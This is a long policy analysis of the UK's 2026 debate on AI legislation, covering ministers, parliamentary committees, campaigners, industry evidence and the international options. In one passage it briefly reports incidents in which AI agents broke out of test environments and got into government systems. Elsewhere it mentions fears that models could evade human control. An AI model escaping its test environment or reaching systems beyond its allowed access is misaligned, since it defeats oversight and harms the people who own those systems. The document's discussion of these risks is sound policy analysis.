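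At Labour's conference, Narayan went further and said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from breaking a ban.

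Another weakness of the copyright argument is that it concerns training in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in the English courts, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. A law on training in Britain does little about models that come from abroad. Narayan made a similar point in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, saying that the spread of openly available models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

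In his speech (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, official transcript), Narayan argued that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he promised, but added that the government would not rely on law alone. He presented AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, as the modern equivalent of bodies that had met earlier technological challenges.

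His history is good evidence that an Act alone would not be enough, but it is a weak argument against having one, since the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has none. The comparison arguably supports the committee's position better, because the committee asked for both a law and a regulator with the power to apply it.

Narayan also reminded his audience that he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. Both measures follow the harm-by-harm method. But most of the attention went to security. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, highlighted his description of frontier AI as a question of national security and democratic power. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported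 his appeal to developers alongside new cyber defence measures.

Burnham adopted a still more urgent tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee. He said that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that models might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants countries to agree, partly through Britain's G20 presidency:

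- people can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and cited £500 million from the Budget for cyber defence, testing frontier models and protecting public services. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not announce an AI bill. The next day, Khan (2026) noted in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that nobody had confirmed any new AI laws.

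Burnham was worried about humans losing control of extremely capable systems, whereas the committee wants a person to be meaningfully involved when a computer judges a benefit claim or a job application. The government could achieve everything on his list without making people claiming benefits any better off.

The focus on security also weakens the case that Narayan made in February. Equality and data protection law may deal well with a biased formula, but Parliament did not write those laws to control AI that improves itself. Waiting for harm to reveal a gap in the law also makes little sense if the first harm could be catastrophic. Ministers can answer that no British law would stop others from building such a system abroad, but this limit on Britain's influence does not show that existing law is adequate.

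### What ministers have promised, refused and left open

| Status | Position | Where ministers stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in 2025, no bill since | Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models | January 2025 reply to MPs |
| Promised in 2025, later put under review | A statutory footing for AISI | January 2025 reply; February 2026 evidence |
| Promised | A stronger growth duty and sandbox powers | King's Speech, May 2026 |
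| Promised, with a condition | Legislation "wherever necessary" | Narayan's October speech |
| Refused | A bill "for the sake of doing a bill" | Narayan at Labour's conference |
| Under consideration | The "full range of potential interventions" | Narayan's September letter |

Narayan ruled out only a bill for its own sake, which nobody has asked for. He promised to legislate if necessary, but did not say what would make legislation necessary. The committee says the harm it found already does. Without a published threshold, ministers can disagree indefinitely and still keep the promise.

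The government's clearest reversal concerns AISI. In January 2025 it intended to give AISI a legal basis. Thirteen months later, Narayan told the Joint Committee that he saw no reason to change AISI's design because it already had unparalleled access to models before release, though he would keep the question under review. A minister may reasonably change course if a voluntary arrangement works better than expected, but Narayan did not explain why the binding rules promised in the same January 2025 reply were no longer needed.

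Ministers now also disagree about whether a British law is a realistic option. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a UK AI law could lose the country access to the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). His warning is hard to reconcile with Narayan's assurance that every intervention remains under consideration, and Reynolds leads one of the two departments in which Narayan serves. Burnham's new Cabinet committee could settle the disagreement, but its stated purpose of seizing the opportunities of AI while managing it safely is consistent with either position.

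## What campaigners, other MPs and industry want

Ten organisations want a stricter version of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' AI Bill, and a committee of MPs has published a separate plan for regulating AI, aimed mainly at frontier models. Technology companies accept that AI needs regulation but disagree about how much of that regulation should be new.

### The campaigners' letter

The signatories of the 17 November letter to Burnham work on quite different problems:

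- **privacy and digital rights:** Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and Privacy International;
- **racial equality and online abuse:** Action for Race Equality and Glitch;
- **law and access to justice:** JUSTICE and the Public Law Project;
- **children online:** the 5Rights Foundation;
- **trade and research:** the Trade Justice Movement and the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

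Big Brother Watch, Glitch, JUSTICE and Privacy International all gave oral evidence to the inquiry, so their support is not an independent check on the committee's conclusions. It does suggest that they think the committee understood their evidence.

The signatories asked for an AI Bill that would, at minimum:

- place mandatory obligations on those involved at every stage of the AI lifecycle;
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
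- guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account;
- ratify the Framework Convention;
- contain no exemptions that would make it harder to protect rights meaningfully.

Only the bar on exemptions clearly goes beyond the committee's main demands. The signatories help to explain it with examples of systems that had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and others that officials used without proper scrutiny to make life-changing decisions about people seeking refuge. A government drafting an AI law might well want to exempt its own police and border officials. People subject to their decisions cannot choose to deal with someone else, so an exemption could remove protection where they need it most.

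But some exemptions are hard to avoid. If police had to tell everyone when they used AI, they could not use it to follow a suspect secretly. The signatories may have allowed for this, since they objected only to exemptions that weaken meaningful protection. Even then, ministers and campaigners could disagree about almost every exemption.

Privacy International advised the inquiry to treat AI like any other technology and expect it to comply with human rights law. The charity also wants a binding law for AI, which goes further than Narayan's defence of existing law. It described AI as infrastructure that creates new dependencies. A right to challenge a single decision does little for a council that can no longer work without its supplier's software. Privacy International also complained that the government kept promoting AI despite earlier failures of public IT projects.

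The signatories wrote that the missed deadline gave them "little confidence" in the government's commitment to dealing with AI's risks. They also reminded Burnham of his promise at Labour's conference to be "clear-eyed" about those risks.

They also told him that polling had consistently shown public support for AI regulation, but gave no figures, dates or question wording. Ministers would learn little from a general question anyway. Narayan says AI is already regulated, so someone who supports "regulation" could be content with his approach or want everything in the letter. Ministers would learn more from a poll about a specific measure, such as requiring a regulator's permission before a council can score benefit claims, especially if the question mentioned the likely cost.

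### The MPs who start from frontier safety

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, the day after the letter. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, including its chair, Byrne. Under the two-month convention, the government should reply by 18 January 2027.

The inquiry had opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's press notice *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs agreed their report four weeks later and plan to publish more.

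They made an economic case for safety law, citing OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth, which they valued at up to £38 billion of extra output each year. But they argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that trust had fallen because of recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Narayan also believes that adoption depends on trust, so ministers can hardly reject that premise. However, the OECD figures do not measure how much of the growth depends on a new law.

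The business committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and public experts disagree about whether a model is safe. Narayan defended AISI on the grounds that it has unparalleled access to models before release, but a developer can give AISI full access and still release a model that AISI considers dangerous.

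The MPs found ten gaps in the UK's framework. The table pairs each gap with the most similar of the human rights committee's main demands, though the match is often loose.

| Gap found by the business committee | Closest demand from the human rights committee |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Risk tiers |
| No statutory powers to get access to models | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
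| No independent verification of safety claims | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release | Duties at every stage of the AI lifecycle |
| No proof of safety before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Oversight of AI harms |
| No powers to restrict or halt deployment | Bans, and a regulator that can punish breaches |
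| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Due diligence duties and a contact point for complaints |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that make the model work. Other people can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

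The business committee proposed five approaches and argued that none would be enough alone:

- targeted laws and regulations against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a digital rights framework that gives people protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

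### Where the two plans overlap

The two committees agree most about developers. Both want the law to make developers prevent harm, and both want someone outside the company to check dangerous systems before release. A single Act could serve both committees, but much would depend on how it defined harm. The duty to prevent harm would serve both if it covered discrimination. If it covered only mass casualties or loss of control, a developer could comply without checking whether its model ranked job applicants fairly.

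The business committee's list of gaps hardly covers deployers, although much of the human rights committee's scheme concerns them. If a council's software wrongly flagged a woman's housing benefit claim, testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would not help her find out why or get a person to reconsider the decision.

The digital rights framework could help her, because she lacks protections and remedies. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave digital rights about two pages of its report, compared with fourteen for the ten gaps. The human rights committee offers ministers a much fuller plan for everyday decisions.

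So far, Burnham has moved closer to the business committee. When he set out his four guardrails on 30 November, Byrne told him they echoed the report, according to the transcript Byrne published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham's calls for rapid incident reporting and independent checks match two of the ten gaps. But he presented them as principles for an international conversation, whereas the business committee wants statutory powers in the UK.

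Burnham also read out part of a letter he had just received from AISI, which warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. The warning is significant support for the business committee because it comes from the government's own experts. But it concerns a possible future danger, while many of the human rights committee's examples have already happened.

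### What companies accept

The signatories of the November letter claimed that industry also supports transparency and accountability. The companies that gave evidence largely did so in principle. Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that regulating AI was necessary but "must be done well". In its *GNI Submission to the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the Global Network Initiative advocates regulation grounded in international human rights law. Its members include leading technology companies as well as campaigners.

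Ginny Badanes of Microsoft went further than Walden on 25 February. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people deserve to know when AI materially shapes a decision affecting their rights, for example about a job. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked what she would recommend in the committee's place, she called for "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems". Although Badanes called the UK's current approach sensible, Microsoft is closer to the committee than to ministers on this point, because a recruitment tool can have a high impact without being a frontier model.

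The companies were less forthcoming about who should pay when AI causes harm. Baroness Chakrabarti asked about a chatbot that gave bad legal advice or encouraged someone towards suicide. Badanes said responsibility should follow "meaningful control", which could lie with the developer, the deployer, the platform or a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta left the legal framework to Parliament and said a court would need to consider who was best placed to guard against the harm. Neither of them said whom a victim should sue, though both answers fit the committee's view that responsibility belongs with those best able to prevent harm.

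### What companies fear

Google worried mainly about duplication. Walden argued that "anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI", so policymakers should check that a gap exists before filling it. This is a reasonable test, but Narayan's evidence showed that the government has not carried it out thoroughly.

Walden also preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators. Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, then a Labour member of the committee, asked who would be responsible if an accountant used AI and wrongly told a client that she owed £5,000. Walden said the profession's regulators should provide guidance. Guidance might prevent some mistakes, but it would not determine who compensates the client.

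Badanes worried more about conflicting national rules. She conceded that companies as big as Microsoft could manage the cost, saying "we will figure it out", but she was concerned that a variety of approaches might fail to address the real risks. Sherman added that Meta can adapt a service more easily than a model, because it does not build separate models for Britain, France and the United States.

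However, he also gave an example of a national law that had effects in other countries. UK data protection law gives people a right to see the information Meta holds about them. Meta built tools to comply with that law and similar ones elsewhere, then offered the tools to users worldwide. A British AI law could likewise raise standards abroad, at least where a company finds it simpler to treat all users alike.

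Smaller companies disagree among themselves. ACT | The App Association's *Submission of ACT* (2025), written on behalf of thousands of small software and technology firms, warned Parliament against "sweeping new authorities or agencies" that overlap awkwardly with existing rules. It also opposed requiring developers to disclose training data, and argued that the best way to judge a model is to test it in the settings where people will use it, on data that represents those people.

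James Drayson, who runs Locai Labs, a British start-up that adapts openly available models and offers a rival to ChatGPT, wanted almost the reverse. At a hearing in January, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the current framework was inadequate, and proposed an independent body with direct access to the training data behind foundation models. He accepted that the data is commercially confidential. The body could inspect it without publishing it, which might meet some of the app developers' concerns. Testing a model can show that it treats one group worse, but may not reveal that the developer trained it on private records.

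Two other witnesses at the same hearing backed strong rules. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit AI research organisation, wanted independent auditors to examine how developers build their models, and asked for whistleblower protection. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who advises companies on responsible AI, called for legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman. She also suggested compulsory insurance, which would make insurers assess the risk of each use. This approach might fail if insurers won the exclusions for AI that Hooper described.

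These witnesses have interests of their own. Drayson promotes his product as a more responsible alternative to foreign AI, and stricter rules could bring Firth-Butterfield more clients. Google and Meta have interests too, and the rules they praised currently require relatively little of them. Neither company named a country whose AI rules protect human rights well. Sobel went further in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, saying that no country's approach was fit for purpose, which he saw as a reason to write a new law.

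Large and small companies both want legal certainty, but Microsoft wants similar rules across borders, while the app developers want to know how the law divides risk and liability between those who build, test and use AI. Drayson said clarity was "urgently needed" so that big technology companies could not exploit loopholes. A British AI Bill could therefore give small firms the certainty they want while giving Microsoft another set of national rules to follow.

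Developers of frontier models may now be more willing to accept new rules. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought "intervention is needed". His account is second-hand and does not show that any company supports a British law. Byrne had asked whether the companies would accept the prime minister's principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. The worry Burnham described was about how fast AI is advancing, and a developer could share it and still oppose new duties on software that sorts job applications.

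## Whether Britain can legislate on AI alone

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that a British law on frontier AI would not remove the risks and might leave the country without access to the best models. His argument could hold even if the Joint Committee on Human Rights were right about every gap it sees in existing law.

### What Reynolds said

Reynolds told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026 that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a lag, in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He concluded that no country could deal with the problem through its own law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Constantin reported that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing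 before release.

Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Reynolds's fear that some American companies would keep their newest models out of Britain rather than comply with a British law, and that Britain could lose technology it needs to deal with the risks of AI. Criminals abroad could still use those models to attack British networks, while British firms could not use them to find their own weaknesses.

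His account of where AI is developed leaves out Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London although an American company owns it. A British law could apply directly to its work there. Google could move that work abroad, but that would be a much bigger step than delaying a launch.

Officials also fear that AISI could lose early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relayed. Developers might share less with AISI if its findings could lead to a penalty. That would be a real loss, but the present voluntary arrangement is already weak, because developers can also withdraw access for other reasons.

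The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement and compared it to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, Business Quarter reported. She did not necessarily mean a British law, so she and Reynolds may not disagree outright. Her comparison is still awkward for him, because Britain does not let companies sell a medicine just because they developed it abroad. But drug companies sometimes launch later in smaller markets, which is the kind of delay he fears.

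### How often companies have withheld models

The best evidence on access comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld about 26 releases (7%) in the UK and about 41 (11%) in the EU.

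GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. It attributed nine others mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, so these attributions are judgements, but they support Reynolds's assumption that companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules.

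The delays rarely affected the best models, however. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, but European developers could build it into their products from the same day as Americans. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cited the 7% figure as evidence that regulation was already delaying British access to frontier models, but the figure seems much less alarming given that the top-ranked model was never delayed in the UK.

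Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. In June 2024 Meta, which had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in both markets, paused plans to launch its AI assistant in the EU after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on users' public posts. It launched the assistant there in March 2025. Competition law can also delay releases. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act.

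This is a problem for ministers because they say existing law, including data protection law, makes an AI Bill unnecessary. If any rule that delays a model should be rejected, that objection also applies to their own approach.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet Britain had fewer delays. GovAI thought this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A British AI Bill could therefore cause the most trouble after it becomes law but before its codes of practice are published.

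GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. In its data, companies withheld no publicly released model from the UK or EU in the first five months of 2026, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The study is the closest test of Reynolds's claim, but it cannot show what a company would do once a regulator could fine it, because regulators could not enforce the rules until August 2026, after the data end.

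Britain can also lose access to American models without passing any law. During 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, a widely available model, and Mythos, which it had given only to selected organisations. A British decision not to legislate would not have prevented those withdrawals. GovAI suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. Reynolds could reply that a country so dependent on American models should avoid giving anyone another reason to cut it off.

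The evidence suggests that a badly explained law could delay some products, perhaps for months, but not that Britain would lose frontier models altogether. However, nobody has yet tested how developers would react if Britain alone passed a strict law.

### Whom the committee's proposals would bind

Reynolds was talking about frontier models, but much of the committee's scheme concerns British organisations that use AI. Parliament can regulate an employer in Leeds, a county council or the Metropolitan Police, and none of them can avoid a law by declining to launch a product. The table applies his argument to the committee's main demands.

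| Committee's demand | Who would have to act | Could a foreign developer avoid it by staying out of Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to people affected by AI | Mainly deployers | No, for deployers' duties |
| Meaningful human involvement in decisions | Deployers | No |
| Ban on uses incompatible with human rights | Mainly deployers | Only if the ban also covers supply |
| Prior approval for high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers | Yes, for supply |
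| Due diligence duties | Developers and deployers | Yes, for developers' duties |
| Transparency across the AI lifecycle | Developers and deployers | Yes, for developers' duties |
| Ban on systems that risk very serious harm | Mainly developers | Yes |
| Single statutory regulator | Government and Parliament | No |

Ministers could accept several of these demands without regulating frontier AI laboratories. For example, they could require councils to tell tenants when software has scored their claims, and require managers to properly consider any dismissal that an algorithm has recommended. Neither rule would give OpenAI an obvious reason to leave the country.

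But the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that the law already leaves too much responsibility with deployers. An Act that gave deployers such as councils more duties and developers none would make that imbalance worse. Reynolds's argument therefore applies to the duties on developers, which the committee thinks would prevent the most harm.

Parliament could put pressure on a developer abroad, for example by forbidding public bodies to buy a high-risk system unless the seller provided certain test results. A company that refused would lose those sales but could still offer its chatbot to everyone else. Many of the systems that worried the committee's witnesses, such as software for matching faces or rating workers, are specialised products, so losing one supplier would not cut Britain off from frontier AI.

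Britain already applies its data protection law to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. Rob Sherman told the committee that Meta built tools to comply with that law. According to GovAI, Meta also delayed or withheld about 15% of its model releases in the UK. Meta's record shows that a large foreign company will generally obey a national law and stay in the market, while holding back some products.

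Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, also argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reported. This is a good answer on the conditions for using AI in Britain, but it doesn't answer Reynolds on slowing the technology down, because such terms would not stop a company from building a dangerous model in California.

### The clause on AI in the cyber security bill

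Seven weeks before Reynolds's interview, ministers used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to seek powers that could apply to foreign AI developers. The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to protect their computer systems.

According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the bill extends those regulations to data centres, companies that remotely control large electrical loads, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate a supplier as critical to a sector. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that under the bill an operator of an essential service can be designated whether or not it is established in the UK, so ministers were already willing to apply this law to companies based abroad.

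The bill's coverage of AI was less clear. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI agents and large language models, according to UK Parliament's amendment paper, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had earlier proposed an amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, for emergencies in which an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks.

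The government announced its own plans on 12 October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs, Narayan (2026) promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats. He argued that the government should not rely on developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own models.

Ministers tabled the new clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation, in which ministers make detailed rules under powers in an Act, would follow.

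Smith, a critic of the clause, described much wider powers. She said the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and punish those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both fall under the bill as critical suppliers. This could apply even to an open-weight model, whose developer may not know who is using it.

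The two descriptions are compatible, because a minister can seek a broad power for a limited purpose. Much of the power's practical effect will depend on the later rules. A duty to explain an incident at a power station would be a modest burden for a developer, but a duty to test every new model in advance would resemble the requirement that Reynolds rejected in December.

Smith also complained about the lack of scrutiny. Ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it.

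The clause undercuts Reynolds's claim that one country cannot act. Ministers evidently believe that Parliament can attach conditions to the AI that British essential services depend on, wherever its developer is based. They also seem to have accepted the risk that a developer could respond by refusing to supply the power companies and data centres the clause is meant to protect.

The clause does not undermine his narrower point that Britain cannot halt frontier development overseas. It would also do little to address the committee's concerns, because it deals with cyber security. A biased recruitment tool can work as its developer intended without causing any security incident, so the clause would probably never apply to it.

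### Agreement through the G20

Burnham would rather begin with an international agreement. In 2027 Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and he wants its members to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety at their summit that November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the compact would cover the four guardrails he gave the Liaison Committee on 30 November. AISI will publish technical proposals before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

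When MPs asked him about an AI Bill, Burnham indicated that common principles should come before further national legislation. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that fast progress might require governments to introduce safeguards before the summit. He is asking Parliament to wait, which is a softer position than that of Reynolds, whose objection would apply to a British law on frontier models at any time unless other countries passed one too.

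The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because both the United States and China belong to it. If both agreed to the same tests, a developer would gain little by avoiding Britain. The UK also has some standing to lead the talks. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman judged in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the UK had emerged as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts.

But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could block the compact, or sign it and do little. The timing is also poor for an AI Bill. The summit is 14 months after the committee's report, and the next general election must follow by August 2029. That would leave ministers less than two years to consult, draft a bill and get it through both Houses. Business Quarter noted that they had set no timetable.

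Waiting makes more sense for some of the committee's proposals than for others. There is a fair case for agreeing tests of frontier models with other countries first, because separate national tests could conflict. There is no similar case for waiting to tell job applicants in Britain that software rejected them. The four guardrails barely cover employers, councils or police, so even a successful compact would probably leave the committee's questions about them unresolved.

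The same article says that the government published its response to the committee on 20 November and stressed that existing specialist regulators would keep their role. It does not quote the response or link to it, and no copy had been found by 6 December. The summary fits what ministers have said all year, but one unsupported sentence does not establish that they have formally replied.

### The treaty Britain has already signed

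If ministers want international agreement first, they already have the Framework Convention to work with. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 members, including the UK. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes the treaty as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. Britain, the United States and the EU all signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

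A country signals support for a treaty by signing it, but is legally bound only once it ratifies it. The Framework Convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even then, the UK will have no duty to carry it out until it ratifies it too.

The treaty requires countries to ensure that activities throughout the AI lifecycle are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Among other things, a country must:

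- assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and prevent or reduce them;
- ensure that people can get enough information to challenge a decision in which AI significantly affected their rights;
- give people an effective way to complain to a competent authority;
- provide independent and impartial oversight, through one body or several;
- consider whether it needs to suspend or ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.

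These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a country can choose between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Under the second, looser option, a government could argue that its existing equality and data protection law was enough for employers and technology companies.

The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international human rights law. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and still exclude much of the intelligence agencies' use of AI. That would disappoint the campaigners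 who asked Burnham for a law without exemptions that weaken protection.

To ratify, ministers would have to lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the Commons could vote against it. In the UK a treaty does not change domestic law by itself, so ministers would also need to check whether current law meets each duty in the treaty and fill any gaps. When Britain signed, the government said ratification would strengthen existing laws and measures, which implies it did not think them sufficient at the time.

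One likely gap, which Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE described to the committee, is that a human who makes a decision with input from AI has no general duty to tell the person affected. Ministers would also have to show that the present regulators have enough power, money and expertise between them to oversee AI. Amendments to data protection law, and perhaps new duties on public bodies, could be enough without a single AI Act.

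Ratification alone would give the committee and the campaigners much less than they want. The treaty requires countries to consider bans but not to impose any, and it does not require companies to get a regulator's permission before selling a high-risk system.

Reynolds's argument gives little reason not to ratify the treaty. The treaty's strictest duties cover how British public bodies treat people in Britain, and an American laboratory would have no reason to withhold a model because a council had to explain its decisions. Ministers could ratify before the G20 summit, wait until afterwards to set rules for frontier models, and choose the treaty's looser option for private companies if they were still worried about access to American models.

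## Banning some uses of AI and approving others in advance

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to go further than the Framework Convention by banning some uses of AI and making companies get a regulator's permission for other high-risk systems. Ministers have not accepted either idea as general policy. But they have outlawed tools for making sexual deepfakes, and in November they announced plans for a law on police facial recognition.

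### What the committee would ban

The committee recommended a ban on using AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", Rijo reported. It did not draft clauses, but the terms have fairly settled meanings:

- Subliminal techniques influence people through sounds or images that they cannot consciously perceive, such as a message that flashes past too quickly to notice.
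- Emotional inference means guessing what someone feels from their face, voice or movements, for example to score how cheerful call-centre workers sound.
- Profiling means using data about a person to judge them or predict what they will do, such as commit a crime or miss a rent payment.
- Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice, that software can use to identify them.

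The committee added that the law would prohibit the "development and provision" of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by being able to evade effective human control. Its examples were artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence. This ban would cover building a system, whereas the committee's other bans concern particular uses.

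A public consultation would settle the precise list. In its press notice, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the bans "potential areas for action" and mentioned neither emotional inference nor very powerful systems. Ministers could therefore accept the principle and still dispute every item on the list.

### How the EU defined its bans

"Inappropriate" is too vague for a law that punishes people. Banks profile borrowers and phones use biometric data to unlock, so a company needs to know in advance which uses are illegal. The committee relies on the consultation to address this, and the EU has shown that legislators can write more precise bans. The table is based on *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a copy of that article of the EU AI Act from the compliance firm Holistic AI.

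| Committee's item | Closest EU bans | Main limits on the EU bans |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | The technique must distort people's decisions and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| Emotional inference | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Inappropriate profiling | Social scoring; predicting that someone will commit a crime | Scoring is illegal only if it leads to unfair treatment or treatment in an unrelated context; the crime ban covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
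| Inappropriate use of biometric data | Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping; inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality; live facial recognition by police in public | Police may use live facial recognition for three purposes |
| Very powerful systems | None | Not applicable |

The EU also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to manipulate them into harmful decisions. This is one of eight bans that took effect in February 2025, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

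The EU Act's precise wording leaves gaps. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes subliminal components as sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. An app that used them to sell slightly more chocolate would probably be legal, because it would be unlikely to cause significant harm. The committee's wording does not require significant harm. British rules already ban subliminal messages on television and radio, but they do not cover the app.

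The gap in the crime ban matters more. Police could argue that a reoffending score like Durham Constabulary's was lawful if it also drew on a suspect's criminal record, because the prediction would not then be based solely on profiling. The committee's vaguer wording could cover such a tool, but only if someone decided that the profiling was inappropriate.

A total ban on AI that infers emotions would cover some useful products, such as software that helps a doctor notice a patient's distress or, if the law counted tiredness as an emotion, software that warns a lorry driver who is dozing off. Britain could copy the EU ban's exemption for medical and safety uses. But an employer might then describe its monitoring of stressed staff as a safety measure, so the exemption would need to require evidence of a real benefit. The EU ban also does not cover border checks or interviews for welfare benefits,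 where people have as little power to object as they do at work.

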